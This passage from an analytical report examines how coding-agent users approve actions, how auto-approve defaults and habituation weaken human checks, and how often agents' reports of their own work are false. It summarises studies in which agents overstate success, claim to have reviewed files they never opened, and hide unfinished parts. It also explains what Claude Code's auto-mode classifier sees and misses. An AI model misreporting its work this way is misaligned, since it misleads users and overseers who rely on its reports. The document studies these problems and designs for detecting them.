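The shift to auto-approve probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions, while the interruption rate went from 5% to 9% of turns. If that rate depended only on the mode, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under auto-approve and only 1% under manual approval, and a twentyfold difference seems too large. However, experienced users may have saved standing rules that remove many prompts from their other sessions, so they may have lost more checkpoints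 than the 20-point change suggests.

Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also give them more time to interrupt. Comparing interruption rates across modes among equally experienced users would help separate these explanations.

Even if users are monitoring the agent, interruptions are weak evidence of whether they believe it. Users interrupt while the agent is working, usually before it has written its report. A user who later doubts that the tests passed will open the log or ask a question, and neither counts as an interruption.

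### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes its intended changes before making them. Anthropic suggested that many users click through prompts by reflex but look at plans more critically.

Users could also reject plans more often than single actions while being equally critical of both, because a plan contains many decisions and one bad decision is enough to send it back. Someone who objects to 3% of decisions will refuse 3% of prompts for a single action but 39% of plans that contain 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The gap between the two rejection rates therefore doesn't establish that people read plans more carefully. A user may also reject a plan that she broadly likes because she wants one change.

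Interviews suggest that people often read plans quickly too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*. Six of them skimmed plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. These people often accepted a plan and left the checking for later, which doesn't require much belief in the plan.

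The 97% figure is ambiguous as well. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those. The 1,053 paid testers provide better evidence of inattention because they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for the approval rate. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. People may have started reading the prompts less, or the agent may have made fewer unreasonable requests. The mix of users may also have changed, because people who turn prompts off no longer contribute approvals or refusals.

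Many users had turned off at least some permission checks. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses these checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

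The nearest figures from other makers mostly describe what a reviewing model decided, not what users did.

| Product | What needed approval | Who decided | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission prompts | User | 97% |
| Claude Code | Plans | User | 61% |
| HULA, a research system for planning code changes | Plans | Engineer | 82% |
| Codex with Auto-review | Actions that cross the sandbox boundary | Model | About 99% |
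| Cursor with Auto-review | Actions that its classifier reviews | Model | About 96% |

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give the Codex figure in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They also report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than under manual approval. Cursor reports that its Auto-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Felder and colleagues cite the figure for HULA.

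The approval rates look similar but cover different actions, because sandboxes and standing rules decide many cases before they reach a reviewing model. A high approval rate from a reviewing model also doesn't show how carefully people read, since no person made the decision.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics vendor Jellyfish Research, reports that people supervised the agent only lightly in more than 80% of long-running turns. The figure covers only supervision during the work, so a developer who left the agent alone for an hour may still have checked everything afterwards.

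### Who ends up in each mode

Anthropic's figures show the rate of auto-approve rising from 20% among newcomers to 40% among experienced users. Some of that increase could come from sceptics leaving rather than from the same people growing more trusting. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. The experienced group therefore contains only the heaviest users, whereas the newcomers include people who soon gave up on the agent.

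Users also need time to learn that they can change a setting. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to match a preference they had from the start.

Experience is also hard to separate from the kind of work people do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated on a five-point scale how well each user seemed to know the task. Each message from a novice set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert, or 140% more. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the AI model, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. Much of the original gap therefore reflects these other factors.

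The model also rated users as more expert partly because of what they asked Claude to verify, so the people who delegated the most per message were often the ones who asked for checks. This doesn't show that delegation makes people more careful, because requests for checks helped define the expert group. But a long unsupervised run doesn't necessarily mean that the user will believe all of its output.

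People also choose different modes for different tasks. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all the code he writes, often in three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review before it goes out. He may doubt Claude's statements more than its edits, or he may find a bad review harder to take back than a bad edit.

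People choose different modes for different tasks, which distorts comparisons between modes. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may be safer, but Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. If they follow this advice, sessions with manual approval will contain more opportunities for serious harm.

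Some people didn't choose their mode. Garner Health, a customer named in the same announcement, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. In Cursor, a user can change modes by accident. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the approval box for a command includes a second option, "Enable Auto-review", which is already ticked. A user who clicks "Run" without unticking it approves the command and also switches to Auto-review for later ones.

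### When automated review became the default

Tech Dev Notes' *Newly documented features* (2026) records that Cursor's documentation listed Auto-review as the default by June 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already picked another default might be asked once whether to switch, and those who had pinned a default saw no change. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, though Anthropic planned to change their default the following month.

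On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week it would extend the default to new sessions in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who use those apps don't write software, so they may be less able to check the work or even to tell what there is to check.

Before August, Claude Code users in auto mode had usually taken some step to turn it on. Now they may be in it only because they ignored a notice, so being in auto mode is even weaker evidence of trust than it was. Switching back to manual approval is now more informative, because it takes a deliberate step.

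Users whom Anthropic moved to auto mode did not choose it, so a need to justify their own choice cannot explain their beliefs. They could still take the default as a recommendation. Anthropic made that recommendation explicit by announcing that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every safety measure it tested.

Because Anthropic changed the default for some customers before others, the switch could serve as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher put people into different groups. Researchers would measure belief in both groups before and after 14 August and compare the changes:

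effect of the switch = change among switched users − change among users not yet switched

Suppose Pro, Max and Team users gave an agent's claims about licences a 70% chance of being true before the default changed and 76% afterwards, while Enterprise users went from 68% to 70%. The estimated effect of the change would be 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. If the new default moved only half of the first group from manual approval to auto mode, and affected nobody else, the effect on those who moved would be 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 percentage points.

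This comparison assumes that, without the switch, beliefs would have changed by the same amount among enterprise users and people on a personal plan, even though the groups differ in other ways. A new company rule about checking AI output could therefore bias the result, but a new model released to everyone would not necessarily do so. The gap between the two switches may also have been too short for slow changes in belief to appear. The October extension allows a second comparison, with people who do other kinds of work.

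Anthropic's ordinary records could provide some of the evidence, such as how often users open changed files or ask whether the agent really ran the tests. But they wouldn't show when a user reads the licence in her browser, and counting checks doesn't measure what users believe, so researchers would also need to survey users. They would need to do this both before and after the switch, because the calculation uses both sets of answers. It would be better still for a company to change the default for randomly chosen accounts first and survey both groups while their defaults differ.

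### Reviews of agents' pull requests

Records of code review follow the same people over time, which removes some of the problems with comparing new and experienced users. When an agent proposes changes to a shared codebase in a pull request, a person usually reviews them before they are merged. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 such reviews on GitHub in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. It split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

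| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Typical time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on particular lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The longer times probably reflect a backlog, since they include the hours a pull request spent waiting.

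In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than people's, so they hadn't simply become more lenient. Nor were the agents obviously submitting easier changes, since the typical pull request didn't get smaller.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable increase in trust does. They argue that people who had learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But under the checking rule, a reviewer who reasonably expects fewer errors should inspect less.

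Fewer comments aren't clear evidence of less inspection. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would both approve more and find less to comment on. Better code would also produce the pattern that Yu and colleagues emphasize, in which the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They had no direct measure of code quality, and the companies behind the four main agents all updated their agents during 2025.

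A statistical model for each reviewer also included both experience and the passage of time, to try to separate their effects. Experience appeared to matter more, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. But a reviewer's hundredth review always comes later than her tenth, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The study shows that, within months, people can become more willing to accept an agent's changes. It provides little evidence about permission modes, because a reviewer sees the finished pull request and may not have run the agent herself. Her approval also does not show that she believed the agent's description of the changes, since she could have ignored it and read the code.

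### What developers say

Salerno and colleagues come closer to measuring belief. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to take. Of those surveyed, 73.9% said they checked the agent's work by reviewing its changes by hand, 67.0% by looking at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% by using another tool or agent.

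Of the users surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission prompts over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. They still gained confidence by inspecting which tools and scripts the agent had used. This is what one would expect if approving actions and checking the work are separate habits.

Another interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". But the same person described hardly reviewing anything when a deadline was three hours away, then testing the program and shipping it because it worked. Time pressure had reduced this person's checking, with no sign that they considered the agent any more honest.

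The largest recent survey supports the idea that people's trust in AI output depends on whether they can check it. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 14,304 people how much they trust the output of AI tools and agents at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
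| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The two figures aren't comparable because the questions differed. In 2025, developers were asked about the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% distrusted it while 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The 2026 question offered conditional answers, including trusting output only when it is easy to verify. A sceptic could choose that answer, since it means relying on one's own check at least as much as on the agent. Counting only developers who trust AI for many tasks gives a 2026 figure of about 23%.

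Some people do check facts about the wider world. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% of respondents said they were visiting the site more often to check the source of information in AI answers, a smaller share than the year before.

Neither survey used a random sample. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their contacts, social media and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and they may be unusually inclined to look things up.

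### Comparing what people say with what they do

People's accounts of their behaviour match some of the usage records better than others. In the table, the answers come from Salerno and colleagues' survey, and the records come from Anthropic.

| | What practitioners say | What Claude Code's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 47.7% read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default | Users approve 97% |
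| Blanket permission | 22.4% refuse to give it | 62% of users have bypassed checks or stopped prompts for shell commands |
| Stepping in during a task | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent | Users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns |

The answers about interrupting an agent are believable. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so someone who interrupts 9% of turns at random would interrupt at least once in about 31% of sessions. Most regular users would therefore interrupt an agent eventually.

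Claims about careful reading are harder to assess, because someone who reads every prompt could still approve 97% of them. However, Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers reviewed AI-written code differently from how they had said they would.

In the survey, 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. Yet Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had a standing rule that let the agent run any Python program, and such a program can delete files without a separate request. A user could honestly say that she forbids deletion while her settings allow it. The survey and the records cover different people, so they can't show how many users are in this position.

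There is little usage data to compare with the most relevant survey answers. Approval records don't show whether the 73.9% who say they review changes actually open the files, or whether the 62.6% who doubt an agent's claims act on their doubts.

Salerno and colleagues could use their existing answers to check whether people who approve requests more freely also doubt the assistant less. About 22 of their respondents approve requests by default and 85 don't. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference would be about 23 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference. Even a large difference wouldn't show which came first, the free approval or the trust.

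## How often agents' reports of their work are false

Expecting an agent to be honest is a mistake only if the agent is less honest than expected. A user who correctly believes that four in five of its claims are sound isn't trusting it too much, even if she hardly ever checks them. Nearly two-thirds of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed doubted agents' accounts of their actions, and whether that is too many also depends on how often the accounts are false.

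### About one claim in five

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate for everyday coding in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers had agreed to publish, and compared the claims in one work report from each session with the agent's own records up to that point. They call a claim unfaithful if those records contradict it or it goes beyond what they establish, which includes both honest mistakes and guesses. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

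A report usually makes several claims, so the share of claims that are unfaithful is lower than the share of reports that contain one. It was about 20% in a sample of 2,356 claims from the same reports. Yang and colleagues don't state this figure, but it can be calculated from their test of an automatic detector on those claims. The detector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

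One false claim in five is twice the rate the developer with the invoice program assumed when she decided whether to test her discounts. If she would lose 60 minutes by relying on a false claim, she loses an average of 12 minutes for each claim she doesn't check, so a five-minute test is well worth running.

The false claims also cluster. The reports averaged nearly six claims, and if one in five claims had been unfaithful at random, about 73% of reports of that length would have contained at least one. Only 37% of the reports did. Some of the clustering is probably because long reports contain more claims. Even so, a developer who finds one false statement in an agent's report has good reason to check the rest of it.

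These figures have limits. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is weaker than having two people label independently. The logs come from people who published them, who are probably early adopters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who used the same collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, report that the sessions date from January to April 2026 and that Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they could attribute. The estimate therefore mostly describes Claude models from before summer 2026.

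### Real edits, false results

In one session in the collection, an agent made the change it described, but its report was still false. A developer's program kept failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added calls to set up the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its setup routine only when challenged. The routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block began with one, so it had discarded them all.

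The agent correctly reported what it had changed, but its claim about the result was false. Manual approval would probably not have exposed the problem, because the new calls were a sensible response to the error. The developer discovered the problem by running the program.

Yang and colleagues collected 339 disputed claims like this one, in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In the largest group, 110 claims, the agent said that work was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, it said that the code would handle a condition that it didn't. In 56, including the database case, it treated a genuine intermediate step as proof of the final result.

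Agents often made the false claims after successful tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, got a result in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between work and report on much harder jobs. They asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other AI agents, then compared the final reports on two of those jobs with the coding agents' own records. In 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one, the coding agent claimed to have completed work, but its records contradicted the claim. In four of the first six, the agent vouched for code it had never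 run in its final form. In one of these four, GPT-5.6 Sol described the output of its finished program, although the program file differed from every version it had run.

All nine reports that contradicted the record were among the 40 that claimed completion, and none were among the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If admissions had no bearing on accuracy, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. An agent that admits a failure also claims less, so there is less to contradict, but the user still has a reason to find its report more believable.

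In the third kind of job, coding agents modified other agents, and some of the modified agents also made false claims. Wang and colleagues ran 33 of them, and 13 reported at least one outcome that their own logs or stored data contradicted.

### Claims to have read everything

An agent's claim about what it checked is easiest to test when the log alone can show whether it is true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench to test one such claim, that the agent has read the files it was supposed to review. They gave 12 models five review jobs of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The agents worked without a user present and were instructed to explain how they had scoped the review.

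Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the model saw a single line found only in that file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response misled the user, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not disclosing the unread files (27.5%).

| Model | Left a file unread | Of those runs, falsely claimed a full review | Of those runs, didn't disclose the gap | Misled the user, as a share of all runs |
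|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| Four open-weight models | 61% | 61% | 14% | 46% |
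| All models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 55% |

The share of incomplete runs that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 rarely made an outright false claim but usually didn't report what it had skipped. Gemini's figures aren't comparable with the others because it refused the three jobs that involved code and did only the two that involved documents.

Individual reports could be far from the truth. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another run of the same job, Opus 5 reported honestly, listing how many proofs it had read and calling the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

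On these jobs, when agents claimed to have read every file, the claim was false more than half the time. Agents made the claim falsely in 409 runs. They could have made it truthfully in at most 366, the number of runs in which they did read every file.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% in runs where it covered every file. The false claim itself is unlikely to be the cause, because agents missed even more (76.8%) in runs where they admitted a gap. Agents almost never reported a defect when they hadn't seen all of the relevant lines. Users know to keep looking when an agent admits a gap, but they have a reason to stop when it falsely claims a full review.

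In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents in some runs and forbade it in others. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.7% misled the user when delegation was forbidden and 93.8% when it was required, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. However, only 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete when delegation was required, compared with 342 of 600 when it was forbidden, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

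These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary coding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

Fable 5 misled the user in 40% of its OverclaimBench runs, but in another test its rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5, 2026, as summarised by Digital Applied, 2026). A model can evidently be honest about the code it has written and still exaggerate how much it has read.

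OverclaimBench doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, or the models that followed them. The companies' own results for these models are only indirectly relevant. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but those flags included other misbehaviour as well as false reports. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Anthropic's recent models to assert known falsehoods when instructed to, according to the company, but a coding agent that overstates its work usually has no such instructions.

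*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents in November and confirmed 13 of the 15 overclaims that an initial check had flagged. In two of the 13, the agent said it had completed the task although its code passed none of the hidden tests. So overclaiming hasn't disappeared, though 13 cases are too few to show whether it has become rarer.

### What a false report costs

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a false claim, and found that handling the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages. The median was three turns and under six minutes, but the slowest tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

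The minutes cover the agent's responses and the commands it ran, but not the time the user spent reading or thinking. They also include time spent finishing work that would have remained even if the agent had reported honestly. In one case, to correct a miscounted list, the agent had to update a file and deliver the change. In the wrong-repository case, it had to find the right repository and push the work again.

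Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages about the disputed claims, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The software was often still broken in these cases, so the false report may not be the main reason they were dissatisfied.

These figures describe false claims that somebody caught. In Huang and colleagues' version of the checking rule, they correspond to the effort of redoing the work after a check finds an error, not to the loss from relying on a claim that nobody checks. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined an older version. If nobody had noticed, the harm would have depended on what the missing fix was supposed to prevent.

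Agents rarely catch such errors themselves. Tang and colleagues studied 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and found a visible resolution in 1,504 of them. The agent corrected itself in only 2.99% of those, while 91.49% required an explicit objection from the developer. The episodes include problems other than false reports, but they suggest that a user who stops checking can't count on the agent to correct a false report later.

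### Why the rates range from 5% to 80%

The studies give very different rates, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left a file unread | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Modified agents that misreported at least one outcome | 39% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% |
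| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that concerned a false report | 23% |
| Yang and colleagues | Single claims in work reports | About 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on building or improving an agent | 15% |
| Digital Applied | Fable 5's code summaries in Anthropic's tests | 4.6% |

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate reports of the agent's own work made up 22.58% of the problems developers raised, not 22.58% of the agent's reports. That is about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one.

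Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports, though they looked at only one report per session. The two samples overlap only in part, and some of the claims Yang and colleagues counted were unsupported but may have been true, so developers may have had nothing to object to. Still, the size of the gap suggests that developers don't comment on many false claims. Some may have fixed the problem themselves, and others probably never noticed it.

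Tang and colleagues also found that false reports made up a growing share of problems, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence of a growing concern. But the overall rate of problems fell over the same period, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. The increase in share also wasn't statistically significant for editor-based or command-line agents taken separately. Some of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, in which false reports made up a larger share of problems.

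The rate of false reports also depends on what counts as false. Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if it contradicted something in the coding agent's own records. A builder that tested its work on two examples and said so was therefore reporting accurately, even if the work did badly on other cases. The agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases their builders hadn't seen, so a customer who took "complete" to mean that the product worked would have been disappointed far more than 15% of the time.

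### Accuracy by kind of claim

Agents' claims about what they changed seem to be the most reliable. In Yang and colleagues' collection, only about a tenth of the disputed claims misstated what the agent had done or where its work had ended up. These errors could still matter. One agent said a fix was part of a set of changes the project had already accepted, more than an hour before the fix existed.

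Claims about how the code behaves caused the most disputes. About half of the 339 claims concerned the effects of an edit, the conditions the code could handle, or the cause of a problem. Many claims of completeness were also partly about behaviour. Statements like "Discounts now come out right in every currency" were often wrong because they covered cases the agent may not have tried.

The evidence on agents' claims about what they checked seems contradictory. Only 21 of the disputed claims (6%) misreported the outcome of a check, but agents falsely claimed a full review in 36% of all OverclaimBench runs. The most likely explanation is that users notice when a program is broken but not when the agent never opened a file. A collection based on users' objections will therefore contain few false claims about checks, however common they are.

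Agents also seem to carry out quick, expected checks but skip some of the long, tedious ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. So if the developer's agent says it ran the tests, it probably did, but she has much less reason to believe it if it says it reviewed every file in the project.

None of these studies measured the accuracy of claims about the wider world, such as the one about the licence. Yang and colleagues excluded general explanations that weren't about the agent's task. The nearest measurement comes from chatbot conversations. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is therefore about seven times the rate per claim.

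Those figures are a year old. Although 0.8% is far below 20%, they don't show that agents are more honest about licences than about their own work, because the two standards differ. OpenAI's test measured whether a claim was true, so a lucky guess counted as correct. Yang and colleagues would count a guess about the agent's work as unfaithful if the agent's records didn't support it, and only that standard comes close to measuring honesty.

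How the user asks may also affect the answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model responded honestly to 80.0% of questions built on a false premise. If the developer writes "since the licence allows commercial use, add the library to the paid version", the agent may not correct her if she is wrong about the licence.

### Does accuracy depend on the permission mode?

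None of these studies compares the accuracy of agents' reports across permission modes. Smyth and colleagues tested only agents working alone, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues separated sessions by mode.

The closest comparison is between agents in code editors and agents on the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. Tang and colleagues counted about 13 problems per 100 user turns in editors and 5 on the command line. False reports made up 20.36% of the problems in editors and 26.66% of those on the command line, so users objected to false reports roughly 2.7 times per 100 turns in editors and 1.4 times on the command line. On the face of it, agents with more freedom reported more accurately.

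But developers who delegate more may also miss more errors, which would produce the same pattern. The two groups also used different agents for different work, and a command-line turn may cover much more work. A fair test would give the same agent the same jobs in each mode and check its reports against its logs, as Smyth and colleagues did, so that the result didn't depend on anyone noticing an error.

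The mode may affect the accuracy of some claims more than others. An agent that can run commands freely may test its work more often and so have better grounds for saying that it works. An agent left alone for longer also has more to report, which gives it more chances to report something false. The mode should make little difference to claims about file reviews in Claude Code, which reads project files without asking in either mode. A user under manual approval therefore has no better evidence than a user in auto mode that the agent read every file.

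## Designs that keep approval of actions apart from belief in claims

If approving an agent's actions gives a user little evidence about its claims, the user needs another source of evidence. Some tools compare the claims with session records, while others show the user the evidence. Automated review is an example of how a product can judge actions without relying on the agent's word, though it neither checks claims against records nor shows the user evidence.

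### A reviewer that ignores the agent's explanations

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent uses to act. Anthropic withholds from the classifier the output of those commands and the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its own commands.

If neither the user's standing rules nor Claude Code's exemptions for routine actions settle whether to allow an action, it goes to a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, this second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, though it also let more dangerous ones through.

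Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because the agent could use it to justify its own actions, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved them. When the company tried including the agent's messages and the command output, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to determine what the user authorised.

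In the invoice session, the classifier might review the test command, but it cannot tell whether the tests passed because it never receives the output. It also cannot tell whether the agent opened the licence because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's requests to the classifier leave out read-only lookups such as file reads. If the classifier blocks an action, the developer gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks. If it blocks nothing, she gets no notification, but that is no reason to believe any of the agent's four claims.

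Leaving out the output makes even actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a numbered job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that don't depend on the agent. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and shows the classifier the result. A tool that checks claims could use the same method.

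The classifier does read one kind of report. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's work and final report before the first agent reads it, and Claude Code adds a security warning if the classifier flags a problem. This check is meant to catch agents hijacked by hostile content, so it could miss an ordinary false statement about tests. If the classifier is unavailable, the report comes with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Anthropic's documentation describes no such note for the report the user reads.

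### Checking claims against the session record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check the claims themselves. It gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's complete report and the record of the session up to that point, including the conversation, the commands and their output. The model picks out the statements it can check, compares each with the record and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving the evidence and its reasons. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had found in disputed reports, such as crediting a real test result to the wrong version of the code.

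FaithDetector needs almost everything that Anthropic withholds from its classifier. This is a good reason to use separate reviewers for actions and claims, because a single reviewer checking the agent's prose would also read the agent's arguments for its next command.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

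| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines how many of the claims given a label deserve it with how many of the claims that deserve the label get it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two labels' scores. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49) comes mostly from unfaithful claims, where the simple request missed two in five.

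This difference is large enough to change whether a user should test a claim. FaithDetector left 1,893 claims unflagged, of which 63 (3.3%) were unfaithful. If relying on a false claim wastes 60 minutes of the developer's time, she loses an average of 2 minutes by trusting an unflagged one, so a five-minute test isn't worth running. After the simple request, 9.8% of unflagged claims were unfaithful, so she would lose an average of 5.9 minutes and the test would still be worthwhile. These are averages over all claims, however, and a sweeping statement like "discounts are correct in every currency" probably deserves more suspicion than most.

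The detector's real accuracy may be lower than 93.06%. The researchers who built it also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share its errors. They also scored it only on claims that the available records could settle. In their separate collection of disputed claims, 56 of 395 remained unresolved because the records didn't establish the state of the work, which can happen when code, images or information about a running program are missing.

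Even a complete record doesn't settle how much evidence a claim needs. One agent reported that installing a program's dependencies had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and such installations normally create it. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted it. A developer who saw many flags like that might stop reading them.

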